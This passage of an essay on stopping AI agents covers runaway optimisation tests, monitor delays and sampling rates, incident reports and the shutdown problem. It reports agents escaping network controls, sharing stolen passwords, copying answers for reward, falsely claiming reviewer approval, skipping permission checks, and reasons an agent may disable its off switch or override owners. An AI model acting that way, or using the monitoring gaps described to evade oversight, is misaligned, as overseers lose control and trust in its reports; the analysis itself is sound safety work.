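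The squared penalty also limits how high the score can go but not how low. Pihlakas's argument that set points lower the stakes therefore holds only near the target. The stakes become enormous far from the target, and an agent facing a loss of a million points on one goal would accept serious damage to its other goals to reduce that loss.

Pihlakas acknowledges several other difficulties, one of which is that people change their minds. An agent should accept a new set point without resisting the change or trying to cause it. If the owner now wants a coat of 200 micrometres, an agent that judges the new order by the old target expects to lose 10,000 points by obeying. He offers general principles for this problem but says the details still need work and testing.

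Goals can also conflict or compete for time. An agent that always attends to its most neglected need might run back and forth between food and water and get too little of both. A goal that is out of reach can take up all the agent's effort because it remains the furthest from its target. At a distance of 10, a gain of 0.1 is worth about 2 points, enough to justify letting another goal slip by 1.4. Pihlakas concludes that some goals have to be abandoned, which means someone must decide which ones.

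His practical evidence is workforce-planning software that he built with goals of this type. The software has been in use for about 15 years, which suggests that the scoring works for scheduling, but a scheduling program has little opportunity to resist its operators.

### BioBlue: four tasks for two small models

A language model usually gets only a description of the goal and some feedback. In *BioBlue* (2025, revised February 2026), Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether that is enough to keep a model on target.

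They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, both small models from 2024, and ran each model through ten trials of 100 steps on every task. At each step, a simple simulation reported the current state and the model replied with an amount to harvest or consume. In tasks with two goals, the simulation gave a separate reward for each. The whole history stayed in the conversation, although the model needed only the current state to choose well.

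One task was to harvest potatoes that grew back faster when more of them remained. GPT-4o mini harvested too little. At the end of one run, it was still cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4, although the stock had levelled off at 20 and recovered fully even after a harvest of 4. Harvesting 4 every time would have produced a third more food and avoided the variation that the instructions warned against. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested so much that it slowed the regrowth.

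In another task, the model had to keep a level near a single target. Random changes pushed the level up or down, and the model could add to it but not reduce it. Errors of up to 10 units carried no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty grew in proportion to the distance, so it was milder than Pihlakas's squared penalty. Both models mostly kept the level near the target.

Performance was much worse with a second, independent set point. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both levels for seven steps, then added 5 units to the second when it was already 3 above target. From step 31 it raised the amount it added by 5 at nearly every step, reaching 325 by step 99. The second level finished 10,978 units above its target of 100, while the first finished only 3 above. In another run, the same model did well for 41 steps, but the second level then began to climb and ended 227 above target.

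Pihlakas and Kuriakose report runaway consumption in both models. But the one extract they print from Claude 3.5 Haiku on this task shows a milder fault, in which the model used only the amounts 0 and 7 and one level stayed about 15 units too high.

The remaining task had no set points. The model divided up to 10 units per step between two totals, and each unit added to a total earned less as that total grew, so a balanced split was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gradually shifted towards the first total and gave it everything from step 11. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154; an even division would have made each 615. If the reward followed the logarithm of each total, one more unit in the second total would by then have earned about seven times as much as one more in the first.

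When the prompt included a sentence recommending balance, the results improved, but some runs still failed. In one run with this hint, GPT-4o mini divided its units equally at first, then put everything into the second total from step 6 and finished with 125 and 1,105. Claude 3.5 Haiku did much better in one of its runs with the hint, ending with 659 and 571.

### How much weight the runs can bear

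These runs show that a model can begin well, receive clear feedback and still go far past a target, but they don't show how often this happens. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose the extracts to illustrate kinds of failure and report no aggregate scores, though they published the raw logs. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta say in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that some trials succeeded to the end. In discussion of that post, the team explained that averages hide when individual runs go wrong. That is a fair reason not to average the curves, but one could still count the failed runs. With ten trials, even a count would give an imprecise failure rate, since three failures would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

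The same post reports that models usually do not recover once runaway behaviour begins. The simulation makes recovery look harder than it is, because only random changes of a few units can bring a level down. If a model stopped consuming when a level was 300 units above target, the level would stay far too high for dozens of steps.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations:

- The model may continue the pattern of its own recent replies instead of following the instructions, which they call self-imitation.
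- It may have a learned habit of maximising that takes over when it is uncertain.
- Training may have added up different rewards in a straight line, which makes it acceptable to pursue one goal and neglect the rest.
- A long, repetitive exchange may shift the model's internal state. They compare this, cautiously, to boredom or fatigue.

The printed replies fit self-imitation best. In the run that ended at 10,978, the amounts go 15, 20, 25, 30, 35. In the balancing run with the hint, GPT-4o mini's replies go from 5 and 5 to 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and so on to 0 and 10. Both look like continuations of a number sequence. A model maximising consumption from an unlimited supply would have no reason to increase the amount in steps of five. In the run that ended 227 above target, the amounts even fall near the end, from 10 to 3, one unit at a time.

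Adding rewards linearly could explain why the models neglected the total in the balancing task. It doesn't explain the runaway level, because consuming more there reduced the reward for that goal. The prompts may have contributed by telling the models to "optimise for the best rewards", but the same phrase appeared in the single-set-point task, where the models mostly succeeded.

The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* also favours self-imitation as the explanation, and adds that nobody yet knows why the problem appears only with several goals. Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, proposes shortening the history or showing the model only the current state, which could help test for self-imitation. If the model then stops consuming when the level is 228 units too high, its earlier replies were probably the cause. If it goes on consuming, a habit of maximising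 becomes more plausible. The plan also includes building an automatic detector and measuring how often and how early different models flip.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of *BioBlue* on 2026 models. Current models are much more capable than the two in the study and might pass these tasks easily, so *BioBlue* is better as a reason to run long tests than as evidence about today's systems.

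### Agents that report progress they have not made

More recent evidence comes from agents doing long jobs on real software, where the trouble is judging the result. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website to increase sign-ups. A program simulated the visitors, whose response depended on features such as page length and the number of steps in the form. The agent could not see the sign-up count directly.

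Park and Choi varied who decided whether to keep each change to the site, with three runs of six rounds for each arrangement. The site began with an average of 33 sign-ups. Across all 54 rounds, the agent described every change as an improvement, but in 56% of the rounds the change brought no gain.

| Who decided | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Best sign-ups reached | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
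| The agent | 56% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model that read the files | 44% | 100 | 87 |
| The measured sign-up count | 0%, by design | 113 | 113 |

In one run, the agent removed unnecessary steps and rewrote the landing page, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 in three rounds. It then added customer testimonials and an email box, both standard marketing advice, and sign-ups fell to 91. A rule such as "stop when your changes no longer help" would never have stopped this agent if the rule relied on the agent's own reports.

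The stronger model was more critical, but it also rejected 38% of the real improvements. It could read every line of the site, but that didn't show how these visitors would react. When Park and Choi replaced the sign-up target with five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as a form with exactly three steps, the same judge accepted no unproductive changes. The agent kept polishing the wording after meeting all five requirements. The protocol ran for six rounds regardless, so this doesn't show whether the agent would have stopped if allowed to.

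The study is a small pilot with one agent model and simulated customers. Its outcome measure was also imperfect because it counted removing email verification as a gain, although a real business might not want the extra unverified accounts. Still, the contrast between the two tasks is persuasive. A completion check works when the judge can see whether the work is complete, and using a cleverer judge only partly makes up for it when the judge can't.

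### When the criteria cannot all be met

A clear measurement doesn't help if the stopping condition can't be met. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim et al., 2026) describes twelve weeks of experiments at Amazon in which AI agents repeatedly modified machine-learning systems and kept the changes that improved a score. One system sorted millions of books into nested groups for customers to browse. Its main score, coherence, measured how similar the books in each group were.

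The agent found that it could raise coherence by making more and smaller groups. At the extreme, a group containing one book is perfectly coherent but useless for browsing. Chandran and colleagues call this metric fixation, meaning that the agent pursues a number without checking whether it is the right one. They limited the number of levels and added a measure of whether the groups were usable. They also explained in the agent's instructions why each measure mattered, and had people check the results between runs. These changes reduced the problem but did not solve it.

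The agent, together with changes of direction from a human researcher, raised coherence from 0.348 to 0.735. But the team had three criteria for usable groups, covering coherence, genre purity and typical group size, and no attempt met all three at once in 15 runs and more than 150 attempts.

Chandran and colleagues conclude that the criteria conflict, which is plausible. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 150 failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. But the attempts were far from independent. The agent tried training for 100 passes through the data at least six times, despite a written instruction not to repeat that failed experiment. In one run it spent five attempts in a row on changes that made almost no difference. A better search might have found a solution.

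A set-point objective makes the consequence easy to see. Suppose coherence is best with 10 books in a group and browsing is best with 50. The combined penalty for a group of x books is

(x − 10)² + (x − 50)²

which is lowest at x = 30, where it is still 800. If the stopping condition requires x to be within 5 of both targets, the agent never meets it and works until somebody ends the run or the money runs out. Such a condition may be worse than none, because a person who reads it in the specification could reasonably assume that the system will stop.

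The agent could instead stop when no available change lowers the total penalty, which would happen at 30. That rule handles the conflict, but it depends on correctly judging that no further change would help, and Park and Choi's agent expected every change to help. At Amazon, a separate AI looked for stagnation in a sister project by checking whether the best score had risen by at least 8% over five attempts. When it found too little progress, it suggested a new direction, so even a correct diagnosis led to more work.

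The unmet criteria had some diagnostic value. After enough failures, the human researcher stopped trying to make the model satisfy all three and designed a separate step to process its output. The agent could not make that decision because it could change only how it trained the model.

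## Choosing the stopping point and detecting it in time

Grouping similar books helps customers to browse, but Amazon's agent could raise its coherence score well past the point where the groups were useful. This is an example of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the law with exams. Marks normally reflect what students know, but students with a strong enough incentive may cheat, which raises their marks without increasing their knowledge.

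Typically, the true goal improves along with the proxy at first, then gets worse while the proxy keeps rising. The best place to stop is the true goal's peak, but someone who watches only the proxy can't see it, because the proxy rises both before and after it. Choosing a stopping point therefore takes outside information about how far to trust the proxy. Stopping there also takes a monitor and an operator quick enough to act in time.

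### How far to trust the proxy

Karwowski and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, where training favours whatever behaviour earns reward. Their agents acted in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses one square at a time. They optimised the agents for a proxy reward at increasing strength and recorded the true reward as they went. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. The rewards were random numbers, so this figure doesn't show how often rewards written by people go wrong. They cite Gao and colleagues, who found the same rise and fall in language models. The effect was weaker when the model that supplied the reward was larger or had more training data.

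The explanation is geometric. A policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A policy's expected reward is the sum of its frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in this space, the one in which expected reward rises fastest. The bound θ is the largest angle that designers believe could separate the proxy's direction from the true reward's, ignoring differences that no choice of policy can affect. If the angle is 0 degrees, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

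Training on the proxy begins inside the solid and moves along the proxy's direction. As long as θ is under 90 degrees, this also raises the true reward. When training reaches a face, it can't continue outwards, so it turns and follows the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Later turns take it further from the proxy's direction, and eventually a step that raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

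Let φ be the angle between a step and the proxy. The true reward may lie up to θ on the other side of the proxy, which puts it as much as φ + θ away from the step. A step changes a reward in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine is negative beyond 90 degrees. So the step is safe for every reward within the bound only while φ + θ stays under 90 degrees. (At exactly 90, the worst case is no change.)

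The theorem expresses this through the amount of proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved. Training should stop before the first step for which

proxy gain ÷ distance < sin θ × steepest possible gain

The two conditions are equivalent because the left side equals the steepest possible gain times cos φ, and cos φ falls below sin θ exactly when φ exceeds 90° − θ. If training always takes the steepest available route, each stretch gains less per unit than the one before, so every step after the first failure would fail too.

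With θ = 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, and training stops when the next step would raise the proxy at less than half the steepest rate. Suppose a run consists of three straight stretches:

| Stretch | Angle to proxy | Proxy gain per unit | True gain, worst case | True gain, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Second | 40° | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Third | 70° | 0.34 | −0.17 | 0.77 |

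The rule ends the run before the third stretch, where the combined angle could reach 100 degrees, because a few of the possible true rewards would not keep rising there. Stopping may well be a mistake, since most of the possible true rewards would have kept rising.

In the experiments, the rule always prevented a fall in true reward, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the simulated world. In about four out of five experiments, the true reward never fell under full optimisation, so stopping early could not increase it. The loss was smaller when θ was small. Karwowski and colleagues reasonably recommend the method for cases where avoiding the fall is essential.

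The more serious difficulty is knowing θ, the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If designers assume 30 degrees and the true angle is 45, the rule permits a step at 60 degrees to the proxy. That step could be 105 degrees from the true reward and lower it by 0.26 per unit. Setting θ too high only gives up some reward, but setting it too low can be as bad as not stopping at all. Designers might estimate the angle by having experts judge a sample of behaviour, if expert judgement is close enough to what the designers want.

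The same geometry gives an alternative that needs no stopping point. The designer subtracts a penalty for movement at right angles to the proxy. If θ is 30 degrees, each unit of sideways movement cancels about 0.58 units of movement along the proxy. Fully optimising this score gives the best worst case among all policies, including those the original training path would have missed, but the method depends on θ as heavily as a stopping point does. A quantiliser does not need θ because it limits departures from ordinary behaviour, though it needs a trusted record of that behaviour.

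None of this is easy to apply to a large language model, which has too many possible states for anyone to list their frequencies. Estimating the frequencies from sample runs is expensive, and the results are noisy. The laboratories' recent stopping rules rely on signs of trouble instead. Before training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked the training tasks for ways to earn reward without doing the job. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges that the check found many faults but missed others, and that the company has not measured how well the check works, which in the theorem's terms means that nobody has a reliable figure for θ.

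OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes thresholds for stepping in during reinforcement learning. Depending on how severe the misbehaviour is, the company contains the model immediately, corrects the problem during the run or deals with it before the next one. This rule needs no geometry, but the company can apply it only after somebody notices the misbehaviour, and by then training is probably past the peak. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when the proper tools weren't working, and sometimes earned reward for it.

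### How far the work runs on

A system keeps working after it passes its stopping point, for a time T that is the sum of four delays: the wait for the next measurement, the time to recognise a problem and raise the alarm, the time to decide, and the time for the stop to take effect. If the activity is steady at a rate r, the overshoot is rT. If the activity grows exponentially at a rate g, then by the time it stops, it is running e^(gT) times as fast as when it passed the stopping point.

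Suppose the cloud copy of the painting system starts buying paint that nobody needs, at £50 a minute. In one arrangement a person decides whether to stop it, and in the other a program cuts off its account automatically. The alert and decision times for the human arrangement come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The other figures are assumptions.

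| Delay | Person decides | Automatic trip |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next measurement | 5 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Detection and alert | 30 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Decision | 30 minutes | none |
| Stop takes effect | 5 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Total | 70 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Overspend at a steady £50 a minute | £3,500 | £17 |
| Overspend if the rate doubles every 10 minutes | £92,000 | £17 |

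The last row is for a copy that keeps starting sub-agents that also buy paint. The buying rate doubles every 10 minutes, so g is about 0.069 per minute, and after 70 minutes the rate is 128 times its initial value. The total bill by then is r(e^(gT) − 1)/g, or about £92,000. After 20 seconds, the rate has risen by only 2%.

Shortening the delay helps much more when the activity is growing. If the human team responded in 35 minutes, the steady overspend would halve to £1,750, while the growing one would fall by more than 90%, to about £7,400. To keep the buying rate from exceeding a given maximum, the owner must set the alarm to trip at e^(−gT) times that maximum. This is 98% of the maximum for the automatic trip but less than 1% for the human team, a level that an ordinary busy morning might reach.

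A monitor may also check only some of the activity, because checking costs money. OpenAI runs cheap detectors on every piece of text its models produce under this system and passes suspicious cases to more expensive ones. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's account of the company's report, one Anthropic monitor reads all the reasoning from the company's common agent systems. Another checks 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools, and 0.02% of the rest.

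If a monitor samples each action independently with a probability of 0.2%, there is an 82% chance that it will check none of an agent's 100 harmful actions. The blogger says that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at that rate.

Real delays have been much longer than those in the table. OpenAI's agents reached the public internet on 8 July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and began containment the next day, nine days after the break-in started. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, the earliest of Anthropic's own incidents happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic started reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed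 its breach.

Faster detection alone would not have solved OpenAI's problem. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to a test of hacking ability, in which agents were using a software store as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. A month earlier, another team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's report, the people in charge of incident response did not recognise the significance of these exchanges.

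The company's rule is now to stop work unless staff can show that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building a system that automatically ends a test if the people it pages do not respond within a short time, and tools to halt every test of a given type across the company. The tools would shorten the last delay, which teams can easily forget if they assume that stopping means pressing one button.

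An organisation can make some of the decision in advance. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches* (2026), list what it has to know before it can order a stop: where the incident comes from, the least disruptive measure that would halt it, who controls that measure and how to reach them. It also has to know how to check that the stop worked. A company that waits until an incident to look up its cloud provider's emergency number could easily use up its 30 minutes doing so, and needing a legal order would delay it further.

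### Setting the trip level

A low trip level catches more danger but also interrupts more harmless work. Suppose a monitor gives each hour of an agent's work a suspicion score. Scores average 0 for ordinary hours and 3 for dangerous hours, and both sets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Trip level | False alarms per 1,000 ordinary hours | Dangerous hours missed |
|---|---|---|
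| 1 | 159 | 2% |
| 2 | 23 | 16% |
| 3 | 1 | 50% |

Axios gives the detection rate in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 as 50% of malicious behaviour.

The right threshold for stopping depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, stopping is worthwhile when p times the cost of a missed incident is greater than 1 − p times the cost of a needless stop. If a needless pause costs £1,000 and a missed break-in costs £1 million, the operator should stop whenever p is above about 0.1%. Nearly all alarms close to that threshold are false. A machine can follow this rule indefinitely, but people who have just investigated 50 false alarms may find it hard to take the next one seriously, especially during a hacking test, which produces suspicious activity by design.

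Laboratories reduce the burden by filtering alarms before anyone reads them. Anthropic's second stage leaves about 50 cases a week for its researchers, according to ai.rud.is. But a later stage can also discard a real alarm. If the first stage catches 84% of dangerous hours and the second keeps 90% of those, 76% of dangerous hours reach a person.

Requiring agreement between several monitors can reduce both false alarms and missed problems. If each of three monitors gives a false alarm 1% of the time and misses a real problem 1% of the time, and the system trips only when at least two raise an alarm, both rates fall to about 0.03%. This is true only if the monitors fail independently, and monitors built from similar language models may well miss the same things.

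A single trip level causes another problem when activity hovers around it. If the limit is 100 orders an hour and the rate varies between 95 and 105, the system will repeatedly stop and restart. Engineers usually solve this with two thresholds, as in a household thermostat. The system might stop above 100 and restart only below 80, so small fluctuations don't keep switching it on and off.

An AI agent's restart has to depend on evidence that the cause of the pause has gone, because a paused agent places no orders and so falls below the lower threshold immediately. OpenAI's experience in early July shows how hard this is to establish. After the software store crashed, staff found that somebody had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline on 5 July, removed the shared password and blocked the route the agents had used. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents were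 on the internet again, and on 9 July one used the rebuilt store to get past the network controls.

### Automatic breakers and deliberate escalation

Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors both stop automatically, but they restart differently. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close pauses trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% triggers another 15-minute pause, except late in the day, and a fall of 20% ends trading until the next day. After each halt, trading resumes at a set time without any repairs, because the halt is meant to give traders time to think and find buyers.

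In a common nuclear reactor design, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the current fails or a safety system cuts it, the rods drop and the chain reaction stops within seconds. This emergency shutdown is known as a scram. The fuel still gives off heat, at first around 6% of full power, so the cooling has to keep running. Operators restart the reactor only after they have found out why it shut down.

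*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats both as precedents. It concerns incidents where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It divides the costly but recoverable incidents into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental incident, no system is trying to escape. For example, trading agents might compete for money so quickly that they drain a market before anyone can step in. In an adversarial incident, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it.

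Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidental incidents. These incidents happen when systems interact too fast or depend on each other too closely, and they end once the systems are separated, which a breaker can do sooner than a committee. A company's breaker might limit how many decisions an agent can make per minute, or make the agent wait for human approval at a certain point. Governments could prepare ways to divide a national network. According to Gruetzemacher, these measures are also easy to support politically because markets and power grids already use similar ones.

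Adversarial incidents call for deliberate escalation because an opponent can adapt to a fixed mechanism. The first steps are closer monitoring and isolation of the affected system. If those fail, authorities might shut down networks, cut off the system's computing power or, as a last resort, shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity. Each further step needs approval from a higher level and stays in force until somebody has verified that the threat is gone, because lifting it too soon would let the threat return.

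The harm false alarms can do explains much of this division. A breaker that checks for danger once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If it trips wrongly once in a million checks, it has a 41% chance of at least one false trip in that year. A false trip would be a nuisance at one data centre, but it could kill people if the breaker controlled a country's electricity. Gruetzemacher therefore considers breakers generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures. A possible exception is a breaker with an extreme threshold, meant for incidents that have already destroyed people's ability to respond.

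Gruetzemacher also wants breakers to fail safe, so that the AI system is disconnected if the breaker breaks or someone compromises it. The reactor's magnets follow the same principle. The drawback is that every fault in the breaker causes a false alarm, which is another reason to use such breakers on small units.

The scheme's weak point is that responders may not know which kind of incident they have. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of scope and accepts that some cases will overlap. The Hugging Face break-in was one of them. OpenAI says the agents were only trying to complete their tests, which makes it sound accidental. But the agents also got round network controls, shared stolen passwords and found a new way out after staff had closed the old one. A breaker with a quick reset would have seemed suitable given the stated motive, but it would have failed against agents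 that behaved this way.

A sensible compromise in either kind of case is to let a breaker act first, provided it stops only a small unit, and to leave the restart to a person. A needless stop then does little harm, and stopping gives people time to decide whether to escalate. Gruetzemacher's proposed "safe mode", in which systems come back with limited functions while engineers run diagnostics, fits this approach well. A breaker is less effective against a system that has learned the trip level and keeps just below it, or that falsifies the reading.

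### Harm outside the measurement

A monitor can respond only to what it measures. If the painting robot's monitor tracks pink pixels and paint consumption, it will report nothing unusual while the robot pours solvent down the drain. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar gap during internal use of a model that works on one problem for a long time. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access, then built new tests from those failures and started monitoring whole sequences of actions. The new tests should catch the same failures if they recur, but somebody had to notice them the first time without a test.

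A measurement can also be missing without anyone knowing. From May 2025 to April 2026, the outside contractors who rate answers from Anthropic's models used a version with the filters against biological weapons turned off. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. The traffic came to about 133 million exchanges, according to the ai.rud.is account. A later review of the saved transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse, but during those months a log with no warnings would have looked the same whether the traffic was safe or the filter was off. Operators can guard against this by regularly sending the monitor a harmless test case that it ought to flag, and treating a missing warning as a fault. OpenAI's plans include automatic probes of this general kind.

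In another incident at Anthropic, an employee gave an agent an open-ended job on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions caused it to start sub-agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and the company's monitoring covered neither the main agent nor the sub-agents. People found out only when one sub-agent deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

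An agent's own progress reports are a poor substitute for measurement. Park and Choi's website agent described every change as an improvement, but it may have been mistaken. Some agents misreport what they have done. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions with programming agents, found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. In some severe cases, agents falsely claimed approval from a reviewing agent. At 2% per session, an operator who stops work whenever the agent says it has finished has a 64% chance of receiving at least one seriously false report in 50 independent sessions.

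Checking the result independently is better, but a correct result doesn't prove that the agent did the work. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a program. It exploited a security flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and received its reward. A stopping condition that only compared the two programs would have been met. The monitor could have detected the copying only with a record of which files the agent had opened, kept where the agent couldn't change it.

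## Why an agent may resist being stopped, and designs meant to prevent it

A monitor and a stop button help only if the agent does not interfere with them. Designers can make tampering difficult, or they can try to build an agent that has nothing to gain from it. The second approach is hard because an agent can usually do more of its task while it is running, which gives it a reason to avoid being stopped.

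### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied an agent with an ordinary goal and a button that tells it to shut down. They called an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and they set five requirements for its scoring rule:

1. The agent must have reason to shut down when somebody presses the button.
2. It must have no reason to prevent the press.
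3. It must have no reason to cause the press.
4. Any agents it builds must also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it must pursue its ordinary goal.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) reduces the list to three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last requirement rules out the trivial solution of an agent that does nothing. It also matters commercially, because developers who can't have both safety and usefulness may settle for usefulness.

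The problem arises only for an agent that can take its own off switch into account. Thornley contrasts such an agent with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has no information about an off switch and no way to reach one. An agent with a command line and a description of its own set-up may have both.

Carey and Everitt, in *Human Control* (2023), distinguish an agent's decision to obey the shutdown button from the shutdown itself, which they count as complete only when any sub-agents have stopped too.

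### Prevent, leave or cause

Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent with three options. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, it expects a press with probability g, say 20%. If it tries to prevent the press, the probability falls to f, say 5%. If it tries to cause the press, the probability rises to h, say 90%. In this basic version, the choice affects nothing else.

The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

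- Its ranking of two prospects doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It cares about results, and not about whether it tampered with the button to get them.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
- Its rankings are consistent, so if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
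- If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a better chance of getting it.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers to stay on will always try to prevent the button press, and an agent that prefers shutdown will always try to cause it.

When numbers can represent the agent's preferences, the reasoning takes one line. Let U be the expected score if the agent stays on and P the score if it shuts down. Preventing the press beats leaving the button alone by

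(g − f)(U − P)

which is positive whenever U is greater than P. With the figures above, the agent gains 15% of the difference between the two scores. Thornley's proof doesn't need numerical scores, so it covers more kinds of agent than the earlier results of Soares and colleagues.

An agent that didn't care when it was stopped would have no reason to resist, but Thornley's second theorem shows why such an agent is hard to build. Suppose a research agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in a life of a given length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent can compare every pair of lives and ranks them consistently, each short life can tie with at most one long life. At most 6 of the 36 pairs can then be ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30. An agent that makes finer distinctions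 between good and bad work will care more often about when it stops.

In practice, tampering also takes time and effort, and Thornley's third theorem accounts for this. Suppose an agent paints one car a day until Wednesday, and its operator will press the button on Monday night. If the agent spends all of Monday disabling the button, it can still paint cars on Tuesday and Wednesday, finishing with two instead of one. Thornley proves that any agent willing to give up something now for more later will, in some cases, accept a loss to influence the button. More patient agents will accept larger losses, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

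That leaves the possibility that tampering would always require the agent to give up more than it is willing to. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the law of interrupting AI agents, also identifies this condition in Thornley's argument. The condition might hold for a robot whose switch is locked in a steel cabinet, but it is unreliable for software with administrator access, which may be able to disable its switch with a single command.

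### Nine cars out of ten

A stopping point limits how long an agent has a motive to resist shutdown, but it doesn't remove the motive. Suppose an agent has to paint ten cars, is certain to finish if nobody interrupts it, and can reduce the chance of a shutdown from 20% to 5% without giving anything up. How much it gains by doing so depends on how unfinished work is scored.

| Cars painted so far | Gain if each car earns 1 point | Gain if only the full set earns 10 points |
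|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If an agent earns a point for each of ten cars, its motive to resist being stopped shrinks as it works. After nine cars, the motive is a tenth of what it was at the start, though the agent still gains by finishing. If the score is all-or-nothing, the motive stays at full strength until the tenth car is done. Many real tasks resemble the all-or-nothing case. Software that is 90% finished, for example, may not run at all. Designers who want an agent to accept interruption should therefore give credit for partial work where they can.

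The motive disappears once the task is complete and the agent is certain that it is. If the agent thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the last car needs another coat, it still gains 0.00015 points under the point-per-car score by protecting its power supply. A small penalty for effort would outweigh that gain, but the penalty would have to be a thousand times larger to outweigh the gain when nine cars are done.

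The incentive to resist also vanishes if being stopped doesn't lower the agent's expected score. This would be true if the score ignored delay and the operator always restarted the job later, or if another painter could finish the cars and the score didn't depend on who painted them. If the agent expects a 95% chance of a restart, its gain from resisting at nine cars falls from 0.15 to 0.0075 points. Saving the state of interrupted work is therefore an easy safety measure as well as a convenience. It doesn't help when the operator stops the job because the job itself was a mistake, since nobody can honestly promise to resume it.

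### An agent unsure what people want

A shutdown can also benefit the agent, as in the off-switch game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell published in 2017. The agent's score is how much an action is worth to a human, but the agent doesn't know that value. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

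Let u be the value of the action to the human. Acting at once has an expected score of E[u], the average over the values the agent considers possible. Switching off scores zero. If the human knows u and always chooses correctly, deferring to the human has an expected score of E[max(u, 0)], because the human allows the action only when u is positive. This is never lower than the score for acting at once or switching off.

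Suppose painting a car is worth 10 points if the owner wants it and −20 if the robot has the wrong car. The last column of the table is for an owner who sometimes makes mistakes and is as likely to block a good job as to allow a bad one.

| Agent's confidence that it has the right car | Acting at once | Deferring to an owner who never errs | Error rate above which deferring loses |
|---|---|---|---|
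| 80% | 4.00 | 8.00 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.70 | 9.90 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

An agent with real doubts gains a lot by deferring, even to a rather careless owner. An agent that is 99.9% confident gains almost nothing, and it will override an owner it thinks is wrong more than once in 500 decisions. It will do this even if its confidence is unjustified, which is a problem because people particularly need to be able to stop an overconfident agent.

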